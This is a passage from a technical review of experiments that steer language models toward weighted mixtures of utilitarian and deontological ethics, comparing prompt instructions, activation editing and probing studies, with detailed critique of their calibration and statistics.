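Among experiments with prompts, the closest to a verdict-based test is by Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*. They gave OpenAI models 41 trolley problems and similar dilemmas, either with no moral instruction or with one of three. The deontological instruction made human dignity an absolute barrier to trading lives against each other. The utilitarian one asked for as many lives saved as possible, and the balancing one treated dignity as a flexible limit. None contained percentages. The table shows how often two of the models chose to sacrifice some people in order to save others:

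| Instruction | GPT-4 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% |
| Deontological | 70% | 13% |
| Balancing | 89% | 73% |
| Utilitarian | 87% | 82% |

The jump from 13% to 73% looks like another step, and Engel and colleagues conclude that o3-mini is unwilling to balance the two principles. However, the results for single dilemmas are also consistent with balancing. In the standard trolley case, where pulling a lever diverts the trolley from five people towards one, o3-mini never pulled it under the deontological instruction but did so 96% of the time under the balancing instruction. In another case, a surgeon can kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. o3-mini declined to operate 76% of the time under the balancing instruction but operated every time under the utilitarian one. A model that weighed dignity against lives might behave this way, because it would need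 less emphasis on saving lives to accept a violation that seems mild than one that seems grave.

However, o3-mini behaved much the same with no instruction, declining to operate 72% of the time. It may have been balancing the principles already, or it may have ignored the instruction. Testing several balancing instructions of different strengths would help separate these explanations, because a model that weighs the principles should switch its answer at different strengths on different dilemmas.

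GPT-4's verdicts barely changed with the instruction, and they were two points more utilitarian under the balancing instruction than under the utilitarian one. A gap that small across 41 dilemmas may mean nothing, but it was larger in the footbridge case, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man in front of it. GPT-4 chose to push him every time under the balancing instruction and 80% of the time under the utilitarian one. If the balancing instruction counts as a lower utilitarian weight, this result violates monotonicity.

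Pooling the models' results hides these problems. Across all three models, the rates of intervention under the deontological, balancing and utilitarian instructions were 29%, 49% and 84%, which looks like a well-graded response to the instructions. But the third model, GPT-3.5, refused to decide in 80% of its balancing answers, and Engel and colleagues counted refusals as decisions not to intervene. This lowered the pooled balancing rate to 49%, although none of the three models had a rate near that on its own.

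### Models from 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that varies the percentage weights on ethical theories in the prompt of a model released that year. The Llama and Vicuna curves are a poor guide to current models, which are far more capable and often reason at length before answering. A current model might follow a stated combination rule exactly, yet still produce a step-shaped curve when the prompt gives only percentages.

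The closest moral test on recent models is Philosophy Bench, by Benedict Brady, which presents 100 everyday scenarios and records how models act. In one, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, a news report on the benchmark, some runs used a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) to push models towards deontological or consequentialist behaviour. The deontological push had the stronger effect across model families. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted the most, and it was also one of the three models whose majority vote scored the answers. Gemini refused more often after either push, so a sweep on it would have to count refusals separately.

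Deontological instructions also had the stronger effect on o3-mini. Its rate fell by 63 points under the deontological instruction and rose by 6 under the utilitarian one, though it started at 76% and could have risen by at most 24. In the trolley experiment by Ding and colleagues, however, the utilitarian prompt had the larger effect. The same sweep of prompts could therefore produce quite different curves for a strongly deontological model and a strongly utilitarian one.

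Other recent experiments share only part of the design. Xu and Sun include a 2026 model, Qwen3.5-9B, but name only one theory at a time. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) uses four levels of request, from strongly rejecting a value to strongly valuing it, but doesn't divide a fixed total between competing values.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) has the most similar wording. Its prompts begin with an instruction to be, say, 70% one objective and 30% another, and then describe each objective. The objectives are training rewards, and the model is trained on many different percentages, whereas Llama and Vicuna had to interpret the numbers without such training. The same approach could in principle teach a model to follow weights over ethical theories, but it would need a reward for how well an answer serves each theory and a rule for setting the overall reward when the requested weights are, for example,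 70/30.

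## Weights set inside the network: a calibrated dial and its limits

When the prompt gave the weights as percentages, Llama's response curve was close to a step. Yuan and colleagues got a nearly diagonal curve from the same model by editing its activations instead of putting the weights in the prompt. They looked for layers where the processing of the two theories separates, then used a formula to turn the requested weight into an edit at those layers. When they set the utilitarian weight to 70%, the probability of the utilitarian label averaged 72%.

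### Finding the branch points

Llama represents each token of text as a list of about 4,000 numbers, called the residual stream. This list passes through 32 layers, each of which adds to it twice. First, 32 attention heads add information from earlier tokens. Then a feed-forward network of about 11,000 units adds more, with each unit responding to a different pattern in the stream.

Yuan and colleagues first record each head's output at the end of items from the ETHICS dataset, then fit a simple linear formula, called a probe, to predict the item's label from that output. In Llama, a head counts as relevant to deontology if its probe's predictions for new items have a rank correlation above 0.40 with the labels for acceptable behaviour. It counts as relevant to utilitarianism if its probe meets the same threshold when predicting which of two situations is more pleasant. Heads that pass both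 tests are called "shared". Layer 7 has one shared head and layer 15 has 23.

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin's criticism of ETHICS applies here, since a head that predicts pleasantness may not be involved in utilitarian reasoning. Yuan and colleagues reply that the layers they found with ETHICS also worked on Reddit posts.

They select feed-forward units using a word instead of labelled examples. The model's output layer has a direction that makes the first token of "deontology" more likely, and they score each unit by how closely its input weights align with that direction. In Llama, a unit counts as deontological if its score is more than half a standard deviation above the layer's average. They repeat this with "utilitarianism".

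A branch point is a layer with at least one shared head and different sets of units for the two theories. The second condition excludes almost no layers, because the chosen threshold accepts any difference. In Llama, 25 of the 32 layers are branch points, so "localized" applies only loosely.

Random scores would have given much the same unit counts, so the counts aren't evidence of anything ethical either. The method classes 31% of Llama's units as utilitarian and 30% as deontological, and in any bell-shaped distribution 31% of values are more than half a standard deviation above the mean. About 10% of the units are in both sets, close to the 9% that two unrelated sets of that size would share. Only the effects of an edit can show whether these units matter.

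### Blocking one path

To make the model more utilitarian, the method blocks the path from the shared heads to the units classed only as deontological, about a fifth of each layer. It calculates what those units would receive if the shared heads had contributed nothing, and gives them that input instead. The other units work as before. This is an on-off control, and it had the following effect on the average probability of the utilitarian label:

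| | Llama | Vicuna | Yi-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62% | 81% | 58% |
| Deontological path blocked | 84% | 61% | 89% |
| Utilitarian path blocked | 20% | 15% | 16% |

On Llama and Yi, the two edits pushed the label in opposite directions, which would be unlikely if the units were unrelated to the theories' names. On Vicuna, however, blocking the deontological path made the model 20 points *less* utilitarian than it was without any edit, although Yuan and colleagues describe its response to the utilitarian setting as "milder".

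The experiment also lacks a control that blocks the same number of randomly chosen units, so it can't show how much the search for branch points contributed.

### Getting two directions from recorded answers

To reach intermediate weights, Yuan and colleagues ran up to 14,167 Reddit posts through the model twice, once with each path blocked. At every branch point, they recorded the residual stream, averaged over the answer's tokens. They then needed a utilitarian and a deontological direction for each layer.

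The strongest patterns in these recordings probably reflect what all the answers share, such as their format. To filter those out, the team used Common Spatial Patterns, a technique from the analysis of brain recordings. It finds the direction along which one set of recordings varies most relative to the other. For example, if the utilitarian recordings have a variance of 4 along some direction and the deontological ones have a variance of 1, the ratio is 4. The direction with the highest ratio becomes the utilitarian direction, and the one with the lowest becomes the deontological direction.

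This is an unusual basis for a dial. The formula in the next step treats a larger value along the utilitarian direction as more utilitarian. But a direction and its exact opposite have the same variance ratio, so the ratio can't determine which of the two is more utilitarian. The paper doesn't explain how the team decided. In Llama's layer 17, at least, the two sets of recordings separate clearly when plotted along the chosen directions.

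### The formula at 70/30

Let u be the utilitarian direction and d the deontological one, both with length 1, and let a = d − u. The projection of the stream h onto a direction, written u·h or d·h, is a single number for how far h extends that way. The method converts the two projections into shares:

internal utilitarian share = e^(u·h) ÷ (e^(u·h) + e^(d·h))

For this share to equal the requested weight w, the difference a·h has to equal log((1 − w) ÷ w), where log is the natural logarithm. Many edits would achieve that. The method uses the smallest one, which moves h only along a:

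new h = h + a × [log((1 − w) ÷ w) − a·h] ÷ ‖a‖²

At a utilitarian weight of 0.7, the target for a·h is log(0.3 ÷ 0.7) = −0.85. Suppose a·h is currently 0.4, which corresponds to an internal utilitarian share of 40%, and the squared length of a is 1.5. The step is then (−0.85 − 0.4) ÷ 1.5 = −0.83 times a. This changes a·h by −0.83 × 1.5 = −1.25, from 0.4 to −0.85, and raises the internal utilitarian share to 70%.

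The model repeats this at every branch point for every token it writes. Because the formula first cancels the existing difference, every dilemma gets the same internal share, whether twenty households are waiting for food or only one.

The close match between weights and labels is an experimental finding, because the algebra does not guarantee it. The full formula multiplies both projections by a scaling constant, k, which Yuan and colleagues set to 1 for all three models, though nothing in the derivation favours 1 over 2. With k set to 2, a 70/30 request would have a target of −0.42, almost the same edit they make for 60/40. The internal share would still be exactly 70% on the new scale, but Llama's label probability would be about 62%, its result for 60/40.

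*RAPTOR* (2026) applies a similar rule. It makes the smallest edit that raises a probe's probability for a concept to a target, and makes no edit if the probability is already high enough. It has the same limitation, because the target also applies to a reading taken inside the model.

The logarithm is infinite for pure requests, which have weights of 0 and 1, so the team adds a small number to both weights. The paper doesn't give the size of this number, which determines how strongly a pure request pushes the model.

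### How closely the labels followed

The average label probabilities at the eleven weights were:

| Requested utilitarian weight (%) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1 | 5 | 17 | 29 | 41 | 51 | 62 | 72 | 83 | 94 | 99 |
| Vicuna | 0 | 0 | 16 | 32 | 42 | 52 | 57 | 77 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| Yi-1.5 | 7 | 11 | 8 | 17 | 42 | 70 | 72 | 75 | 78 | 84 | 86 |

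The mean absolute error is 2.2 points for Llama, 4.7 for Vicuna and 8.6 for Yi. Llama is never more than 5 points from the diagonal. Yi gives almost the same output at 50% as at 70%. Its error at 70% is just 5 points, so a tester who checked only 70/30 would miss this problem.

The method did slightly worse than prompting on monotonicity. The violation rate was 0.006 for Llama and 0.035 for Vicuna, or roughly 30 and 170 violations among 4,950 neighbouring pairs. On Vicuna, this was the highest rate of the four methods. These counts don't show how large the drops were, so many may be trivial. The rank correlations, 0.966 and 0.928, were the highest in the comparison, probably because the outputs had fewer ties. Yi has no reported violation rate, but its average falls from 11% to 8% as the requested weight rises from 10% to 20%.

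The table below compares mean absolute errors, in percentage points, with those of three other methods:

| Method | Llama | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Edit at one layer, directions from prompts naming a theory | 9.7 | 16.3 |
| Edits to selected attention heads | 10.7 | 16.0 |
| Weights in the prompt | 15.1 | 17.4 |

The first three methods use the same formula, and each sets its own internal share exactly to the requested weight. Their errors in the text still range from 2 to 16 points, so calibration depends in large part on the choice of directions and layers.

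The paper reports the one-layer method's errors as results on the 100 dilemmas used to choose the layer, but the results for the full test set give the same two figures to two decimal places. One of the descriptions is probably wrong. If the team chose the layer on the test set, that would have helped this rival method.

Yuan and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed or changed. Editing only layer 17 of Llama raised the error from 2.2 to 10.3 points, and editing the feed-forward output instead of the whole residual stream raised it to 15.9. The error rose most, to 38.7 points, when they replaced the directions with ones taken from prompts that name a theory and applied those at all the branch points. Llama's utilitarian label probability was then 50% even at a requested weight of 0. Similar prompt-based directions did much better at a single layer, so repeating a poor edit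 across 25 layers may compound the error.

The error also depended heavily on the technique for extracting directions. On Llama, across six weights from 0 to 100%, it was 1.8 points with Common Spatial Patterns, 23 with one alternative and 47 with another.

### Effects on other abilities

Yuan and colleagues tested whether changing the weights made the edited models worse at other tasks, using school maths problems, trivia questions and translation between English and French. Performance dropped noticeably only in Vicuna and Yi, as the utilitarian weight approached 0.

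GPT-4o rated 500 edited answers from each model for coherence and fluency on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama averaged 4.88 for coherence and 4.98 for fluency, Vicuna 4.58 and 4.82, and Yi 4.08 and 4.50. These are good scores, but the paper gives none for unedited answers, so Yi's lower ratings could come from the edits or from the model.

Some answers also broke the required format and so are missing from the label counts. With one path blocked, this happened to 11% to 15% of Yi's answers and about 1% of Llama's. The paper reports higher rates of format failure for the graded dial on Vicuna at both pure requests, and on Yi at a utilitarian weight of 0. The label counts at those settings therefore cover only the answers that followed the format, which may not be representative.

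The edits slow generation by 52% on Llama, 39% on Yi and 15% on Vicuna, a slowdown the paper calls slight. Extending the method to recent models would also take some work. All three test models use standard attention, while in many newer models groups of heads share some computations. Yuan and colleagues suggest searching for relevant groups first, then looking at the heads within them.

### Where the dial slips

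On Vicuna, the formula alone couldn't reliably distinguish weights above 50% from weights below it, so the team added a switch. The system first blocks the deontological path for weights above 50% and the utilitarian path otherwise, then applies the graded edit. The 4.7-point error was measured with this switch in place. Yuan and colleagues leave the cause of the problem to future work, but suggest that Vicuna's existing preferences may play a part.

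They ran three further tests on Llama, with the following average label probabilities:

| Requested utilitarian weight (%) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Reddit posts for the directions | 1 | 6 | 20 | 33 | 47 | 57 | 64 | 72 | 79 | 89 | 95 |
| DailyDilemmas | 1 | 2 | 9 | 17 | 23 | 54 | 64 | 73 | 82 | 93 | 97 |
| Utilitarianism against justice | 5 | 7 | 13 | 18 | 23 | 62 | 70 | 78 | 87 | 96 | 99 |

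The first test used directions derived from a fresh set of 14,167 Reddit posts, and its error was 3.3 points. This suggests the result doesn't depend on one sample of posts.

DailyDilemmas is a separate collection of everyday dilemmas. The team used 1,160 of them to find the directions and 200 for the test. When the requested utilitarian weight is 50% or higher, the output stays within 4 points of the request. When the request is lowered from 50% to 40%, however, the output drops 31 points, from 53.5% to 22.7%. Each 10-point step above 50% changes the output by 4 to 10 points.

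The test of utilitarianism against justice used the original Reddit test posts, and its output fell even further at the same point, from 61.8% to 23.2%. Weights of 70/30 produced 78%, and weights of 40/60 produced 23%.

Yuan and colleagues describe these results as strong and consistent with their main findings. That is fair for the order of the outputs, which doesn't reverse in any of the three tests, but too generous for calibration, since the average errors are 6.1 points for DailyDilemmas and 7.9 for the justice pair. They don't discuss the two drops. A switch like Vicuna's could cause a jump near the midpoint, but they call that repair "mainly needed for Vicuna" and don't mention using it here.

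This kind of editing often gives uneven results. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that how well steering works can vary substantially with the concept, prompt template, dataset and layer. Each new dataset or pair of theories therefore needs its own response curve, measured at closely spaced weights around 50%.

### An average near 70% and a single dilemma

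Llama averaged 72% when the requested weight was 70%. As with the averages for prompting, the probability could have been about 72% on every post, or high on some posts and low on others. For example, 98% on seven posts in ten and 12% on the other three would also average about 72% (0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 12%).

The reported medians suggest a split among the posts. At a requested weight of 20%, Llama's average is 17% but its median is near zero, so at least half of the posts must be close to zero and the rest must average about a third. At 80% and above, the medians exceed 80% and many posts are close to 100%. Vicuna's results have a wider spread, so its averages predict a single post even less well.

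The mean absolute error can't detect this, because it averages over the posts before comparing the result with the request. A stricter measure would average each post's distance from the request. In the example, that gives 2 points when every post is at 72%, and 0.7 × 28 + 0.3 × 58 = 37 points for the mixture of 98% and 12%. The stricter measure matches the paper's stated goal, which is for each answer to be close to the requested weights on average.

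Some of the polarisation is to be expected. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that, in a simplified language model, the probability of a target concept follows an S-shaped curve as the steering gets stronger. The paper also finds that the effect of a given strength depends on the prompt. If the curve is steep and the dilemmas start at widely separated points on it, most dilemmas will be near one end or the other at any setting. Yuan and colleagues' formula removes the differences between dilemmas along a, but the label also depends on the rest of the residual stream, where the dilemmas still differ.

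The written labels may provide further evidence, because their frequency differs from the average probability by only about one point. If the model always wrote the likelier word, a probability of 72% on every post would have produced the utilitarian label every time, so a one-point match would require probabilities near 0 or 100% on most posts. If the model chose words at random according to their probabilities, the match would be expected however the probabilities were spread across posts. The paper doesn't specify which setting the main experiment used, though it mentions enabling random sampling for another test.

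In that other test, the dial produced intermediate probabilities on a single question. Llama had to choose which principle should take priority in general: A, never violating rights or duties, or B, maximising welfare even if this sometimes violates a right. The researchers asked the question 495 times at each weight. Llama answered B in 73% of runs at 70%, 47% at 50% and 23% at 30%. This is an achievement, because prompted models did badly at this kind of mixing in the experiments by Jang and colleagues. At 10% and at 90%, though, Llama's answer never varied between runs. Results from one abstract question are also weak evidence of how the dial behaves on 495 different conflicts between friends and relatives.

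In a simulated population, polarised posts do little harm if the overall share of labels is right. But a user with only one problem, such as the Saturday question, would almost always get the same label at 70/30, and that label might not change until the user moved the weight a long way.

That could still be sensible, because under expected choice-worthiness each dilemma's label should switch at its own weight, and earlier when more is at stake for the utilitarian. A tester could find the weight at which each post's label switches, ask people who know the theories to judge the stakes, and check whether the weights and the stakes are related. If they aren't, the switching points may reflect accidents of wording, such as whether the post contains the word "promise".

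Averages can also hide dilemmas on which the model's answers move the wrong way. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), every type of steering vector tested increased the average preference for the target behaviour, but 29% to 43% of samples shifted in the opposite direction. The low violation rates on Llama and Vicuna make this much less of a concern for the dial, at least for changes from one requested weight to the next.

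### Is the label a good measure?

Yuan and colleagues argue for relying on the label because its probability is a clean, continuous signal that needs no grader. Free text is harder to score, since even human annotators struggle to judge how utilitarian a paragraph is. An earlier study of political steering had GPT-4o rate free text on a seven-point scale and checked only 21 samples by hand.

Grading free text is difficult. Xu and Sun had two AI models score the same answers for Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. The correlation between the graders was only 0.22 to 0.34 for the Kantian scores, depending on which model had written the answers, and 0.43 to 0.68 for the utilitarian scores. An error of 2 points would be impossible to detect with grading this noisy.

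Yuan and colleagues read the probabilities just before the model names the theory, not at the first token of its answer, and the written labels match them closely. Their results therefore avoid another common objection to reading probabilities. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities can badly misrepresent the answer a model goes on to write.

However, even a precise measurement of the label could easily miss whether the reasoning changed. The method selects feed-forward units by their link to the first tokens of "utilitarianism" and "deontology", and the test then measures the probabilities of those same tokens. The last edit is in the final layer, immediately before the model turns its activations into word probabilities, so an edit that only made one word more likely would score well. The test with options A and B is evidence against this explanation, because neither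 option names a theory and the dial still changed the choice.

The annotators' match rates of 81% and 85% show that the justification usually fits the label, but with 100 answers per model, the true rates could be several points higher or lower. The paper doesn't break the results down by requested weight or compare them with unedited answers, so the mismatches could occur mostly at the weights where the edit is strongest, or they could be just as common without any edit. The annotators also saw only one sentence of justification per answer, which leaves little room for a model to give reasons from both theories.

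Another limitation is that the label comes after the verdict. Samway and colleagues found that order has an effect, so a dial tuned on such labels may need different settings for a model that reasons first.

Counting reasons is probably a better alternative than rating whole paragraphs. Samway and colleagues' AI grader had an F1 score of 0.82 out of 1 against human annotations of which reasons appeared in an answer. That is accurate enough to show whether the share of utilitarian reasons moves from around 30% to around 70%, but not to confirm an error of 2 percentage points. A follow-up could keep the label for fine measurements and, at a few weights, remove the required opening and count the reasons in longer answers. The effect on those answers may be much smaller, since Xu and Sun found that editing one layer along a direction separating the two theories changed free-text reasoning only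 about a tenth as much as prompting did.

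## Do steering vectors select a theory or only a moral tone? The competing-target test

A steering vector built for utilitarianism might make answers more utilitarian only by making them more ethical in general, with more discussion of duty as well as welfare. Researchers usually compare steered answers with unsteered ones and with answers steered in random directions, but these comparisons would miss the problem because they show only that the vector has some effect. In October 2026, Xu and Sun published a stricter check, the competing-target test, which compares a utilitarian vector with a control, a Kantian vector built the same way.

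A vector's effect on the output is a poor guide to what the vector represents. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that some directions have almost no effect on the layers after an edit, so quite different vectors can have nearly the same effect on the output. They used two methods to build vectors for five traits, such as politeness, in two models. The two sentiment vectors for Llama-3.1-8B led to similar sentiment scores, although their cosine was −0.54 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular, and −1 opposite). But two vectors that did almost nothing would also give similar scores, and the same problem affects part of Xu and Sun's experiment.

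### Scoring every answer for both theories

In the competing-target test, an AI judge gives each answer a Kantian score and a utilitarian score. For each theory, it awards 0, 1 or 2 points on three criteria: whether the answer uses the theory's standard, whether it applies it to the situation, and whether the standard supports the conclusion. Dividing the total by six gives a score from 0 to 1. The two scores are independent, so an answer can score high on both or low on both.

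Xu and Sun then calculate two quantities:

selectivity = change in the target theory's score − change in the other theory's score

specificity = target theory's score under its own vector − its score under the other theory's vector

The invented averages below show why both are useful.

| | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Kantian vector | 0.65 | 0.52 |
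| Utilitarian vector | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Kantian instruction in the prompt | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Each vector raises its own theory's score by 0.15, but the Kantian vector also raises the utilitarian score by 0.12, so its selectivity is only 0.03. Its specificity is also 0.03, because the Kantian score is 0.65 with the Kantian vector and 0.62 with the utilitarian vector. If the only comparison were a random vector that raised neither score, the 0.15 increase would look like a success. The instruction raises the Kantian score by 0.45 and lowers the utilitarian score by 0.35, for a selectivity of 0.80.

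Xu and Sun average the specificity of the two theories. If the Kantian vector merely pushed harder than the utilitarian one towards all ethical reasoning, Kantian specificity would be too high and utilitarian specificity too low, and averaging would remove most of that error. The average specificity always equals the average selectivity of the two vectors, so the test can also compare vectors with prompts.

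The smallest difference they count as useful, the margin, is 1/12 (about 0.083), or half a point out of the judge's six. Failing to find a difference that large doesn't prove there is none, especially with few situations. They therefore use an equivalence test, which calculates the largest average specificity still plausible given the data (a one-sided 95% upper bound). If the estimate is 0.03 and the upper bound is 0.05, the pair's average specificity is below the margin. If the upper bound is instead 0.10, the result is undetermined.

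### Prompts separate the theories, and the vectors barely do

The experiment used three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. Xu and Sun built the vectors from 64 situations in MoReBench and MoralChoice. Each vector came from the difference in activations at layer 20 of 32 between a neutral request for a decision with reasons and a request that also named and defined a theory. They tested the vectors on eight other situations, placing the instruction before the situation in one run and after it in another.

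Naming a theory in the prompt gave a selectivity of 0.74 in Llama, 0.93 in OLMo and 0.98 in Qwen. Steering vectors had almost no selectivity. Xu and Sun tested three ways of computing a vector at two strengths in each model, and all 18 configurations were below the margin. The highest upper bound was 0.05. They then repeated one configuration on 24 more situations. Over all 32 situations, average specificity was 0.02 in Llama, 0.01 in OLMo and close to zero in Qwen.

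Some of the evidence doesn't depend on a judge. At the lower strength, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in 20% of pairs in Llama, 19% in OLMo and 59% in Qwen. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of these answers differed from the unsteered one, so both vectors had changed the text in the same way. In Qwen, most matched the unsteered answer.

In one of the eight situations, a teacher who suspects that a student cheated can either talk to the student and follow school policy, or falsify evidence to make sure the student is punished. OLMo's unsteered answer recommended talking to the student. It mentioned fairness, due process and the risk of harming an innocent student, and scored 0.83 for both theories. An instruction to reason as a Kantian produced an explanation about universal laws and treating the student merely as a means, and moved the scores to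 1.00 for Kantianism and 0.00 for utilitarianism. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors changed a few words near the end of the answer and left both scores at 0.83.

The main experiment's vectors were weak, which is a problem because an equivalence test can't distinguish two vectors with the same effect from two with no effect. Even the stronger setting moved the activations only a sixth to a half as far as the instruction itself had moved them on average. No configuration raised its own theory's score by the required 1/12 on the eight test situations. Three had done so on the four situations used for development, with gains of 0.09 or 0.10, but in the test the same three lowered the score by 0.02 to 0.07.

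A follow-up experiment is more informative because it applied the vectors at full strength, defined as the average size of the shift the instruction caused, and at twice that strength. Xu and Sun also built vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones to check whether any pair built this way could pass. The table gives each pair's average specificity, with prompting for comparison.

| | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
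|---|---|---|---|
| Theories, instruction with definition, full strength | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Theories, instruction with definition, twice full strength | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Theories, instruction with name only, full strength | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Tones, full strength | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Tones, twice full strength | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Prompting with a theory's name | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
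| Prompting with a tone | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

At twice full strength, the tone vectors passed in all three models, recovering between 25% and 40% of the effect of prompting. This shows that the theory vectors didn't fail merely because the test was too strict.

The contrast between tones and theories is less clear at full strength. The tone vectors came from instructions that only named a tone, so the fairest comparison is with the theory vectors from instructions that only named a theory. These theory vectors have a specificity of 0.12 in OLMo and 0.08 in Qwen, compared with 0.17 and 0.11 for the tone vectors. The paper gives no result for the name-only theory pair at twice full strength, where the tone vectors did best.

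The word "interchangeable" in the paper's title is also a little strong for the theory vectors at these strengths. In OLMo, two theory pairs reached the margin, though one of them made the answers less coherent or accurate than the quality limits allow. Several other results were undetermined. But even the best of these pairs recovered only about a sixth of the effect of prompting.

### What the two vectors share

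Any two vectors can be split into a shared part and a difference. Writing K for the Kantian vector and U for the utilitarian one:

shared part s = (K + U) ÷ 2

difference d = (K − U) ÷ 2

The Kantian vector is then s + d and the utilitarian one s − d. Their average cosine was 0.90 in Llama and Qwen and 0.85 in OLMo. If two vectors have equal length and cosine c, the difference d accounts for (1 − c) ÷ 2 of each vector's squared length, and the shared part s accounts for the rest. By this formula, d accounts for about 5% in Llama and Qwen and 7.5% in OLMo.

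This has a direct consequence for weights. An obvious way to steer towards a 70/30 mixture is to add 70% of the utilitarian vector and 30% of the Kantian one. With utilitarian weight w, the blend is:

w × U + (1 − w) × K = s + (1 − 2w) × d

The shared part, s, is present in full at every weight. A 70/30 blend is s − 0.4d. Because the two theories' vectors have a cosine of 0.90, this blend points only about 8 degrees away from the pure utilitarian vector, and going from 0 to 100% covers only 26 degrees. Xu and Sun didn't test blends, but blending the vectors this way would add nearly the same vector at every weight.

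To find out what the shared part represents, they compared it with the effects of other instructions on the activations. It aligned closely with the effect of a request to apply some unnamed ethical theory, and much less with that of a non-moral paragraph as long as the theories' definitions. Vectors for virtue ethics, contractualism and contractarianism also contained it. The part shared by an economic and a legal perspective resembled it too, with a cosine of about 0.7, compared with only 0.2 to 0.4 for the two tones. The shared part therefore looks more like a request to answer from some stated perspective, which could be an ethical theory, than like a moral tone.

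The shared part also isn't neutral between the two theories. Added on its own, it shifted answers towards the Kantian side by a seventh to a third of prompting's selectivity. Much of this shift may come from disturbing the model at all, since a random vector of the same length shifted answers the same way by about a tenth, mainly by lowering their utilitarian scores. The shared part's effect was clearly larger than the random vector's only in OLMo. In that model, the utilitarian vectors in the two pairs that reached the margin made answers *less* utilitarian. The pairs had some specificity only because the Kantian vectors lowered the utilitarian score even further.

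### The direction that separates the theories

The obvious fix is to remove what the theory vectors share and steer along the difference. At full strength, this recovered about a tenth of prompting's selectivity, no more than a random vector of the same length as the original theory vectors. Stronger edits recovered more. At four times full strength, the directions separating the theories recovered 19% to 43%, while random directions of similar length recovered at most 13%. The best results within the quality limits were between a quarter and four tenths of prompting's selectivity in every model. At eight times full strength, Llama and Qwen recovered close to half, but coherence or factual accuracy fell too far, and OLMo kept generating text until it hit the length limit.

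These figures depend partly on the judge. In at least one model, a second AI judge scored the edits in one of the two directions along this axis at or below zero. The axis between the theories may therefore give less control than the first judge's scores suggest.

Part of the gap between steering and prompting comes from where the instruction acts. Xu and Sun gave the model a neutral prompt but replaced the state of the prompt's last token, at every layer, with the state it would have had under a Kantian or utilitarian instruction. The probabilities for the first word of the answer were then exactly the same as under the instruction. But the full answers recovered at most a tenth of prompting's selectivity, and the Kantian and utilitarian versions were identical for 9 of 16 prompts in Llama, 1 in OLMo and 6 in Qwen.

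With an ordinary instruction, the model can attend to the words "Kantian deontology" while it writes every sentence. Replacing the last token's state doesn't add those words to the prompt. Testers should therefore be cautious about measures taken at a single word near the start of an answer, because an edit can match the effect of prompting at that word but lose most of that effect in the rest of the answer.

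### Probing studies of ethical theories

Other researchers have looked for the theories inside models without comparing two steering vectors. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) covers six moral systems in 13 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. It reports that each system has a distinguishable direction, but that all the directions lie in one small region related to endorsement, meaning whether the model approves of something. The directions could also substitute for one another in steering, though not equally well for every target.

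This agrees with Xu and Sun that directions for different theories can have similar effects, but it describes the shared structure as approval rather than a request to take a perspective. Both descriptions could be correct, since what two vectors share depends on how the researchers built them. A contrast between a theory instruction and a neutral one always includes the request to apply a theory.

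In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used a different contrast and found a much smaller shared part. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes to tell moral sentences from matched neutral ones, separately for six areas of moral concern such as care, loyalty and authority. The average cosine between the six directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a set of non-moral concepts. These areas come from moral psychology and aren't ethical theories, so the result isn't direct evidence about Kant or utilitarianism. It shows that moral directions can overlap without being nearly identical. The overlap may also reflect emotional content in general, which the paper doesn't rule out.

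In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan trained a probe on each of the five parts of the ETHICS dataset, in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and then tested it on the other four. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on deontology was right on 67% of the virtue items, while one trained on commonsense morality was right on 51% of the justice items, about as good as guessing. They conclude that the models have no single "good or bad" dimension, because if they did, every probe would have transferred about equally well.

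Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan's own later checks weaken this conclusion. When they rephrased the items without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the old and new wordings correlated only weakly, so the probes must depend partly on surface features of the ETHICS templates. Those templates differ between theories, with deontology prompts asking whether a scenario should occur and utilitarianism prompts asking which of two scenarios is preferable. A probe could therefore fail to transfer because the question has a different form, regardless of how the model represents the theories. They still count the uneven transfer among their robust findings, but they would need to test it on rephrased items to support that.

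Steering along the probes' directions changed whether the model preferred option A or option B, but didn't make the model's ethical judgments more accurate. A tester who always listed the utilitarian option first could easily mistake such a vector for a utilitarian one, which is another reason to swap the order of the options.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) separated two distinctions that a moral vector could mix: whether a question is about a rule or about outcomes, and whether the right answer is "acceptable" or "unacceptable". In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the directions for the two distinctions were almost unrelated. The probe for question type was always right on new questions built from the same templates. On 32 handwritten questions with new phrasing, it was right 59% of the time, a score that random guessing would match or beat almost one time in five. A simple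 keyword search scored 75%.

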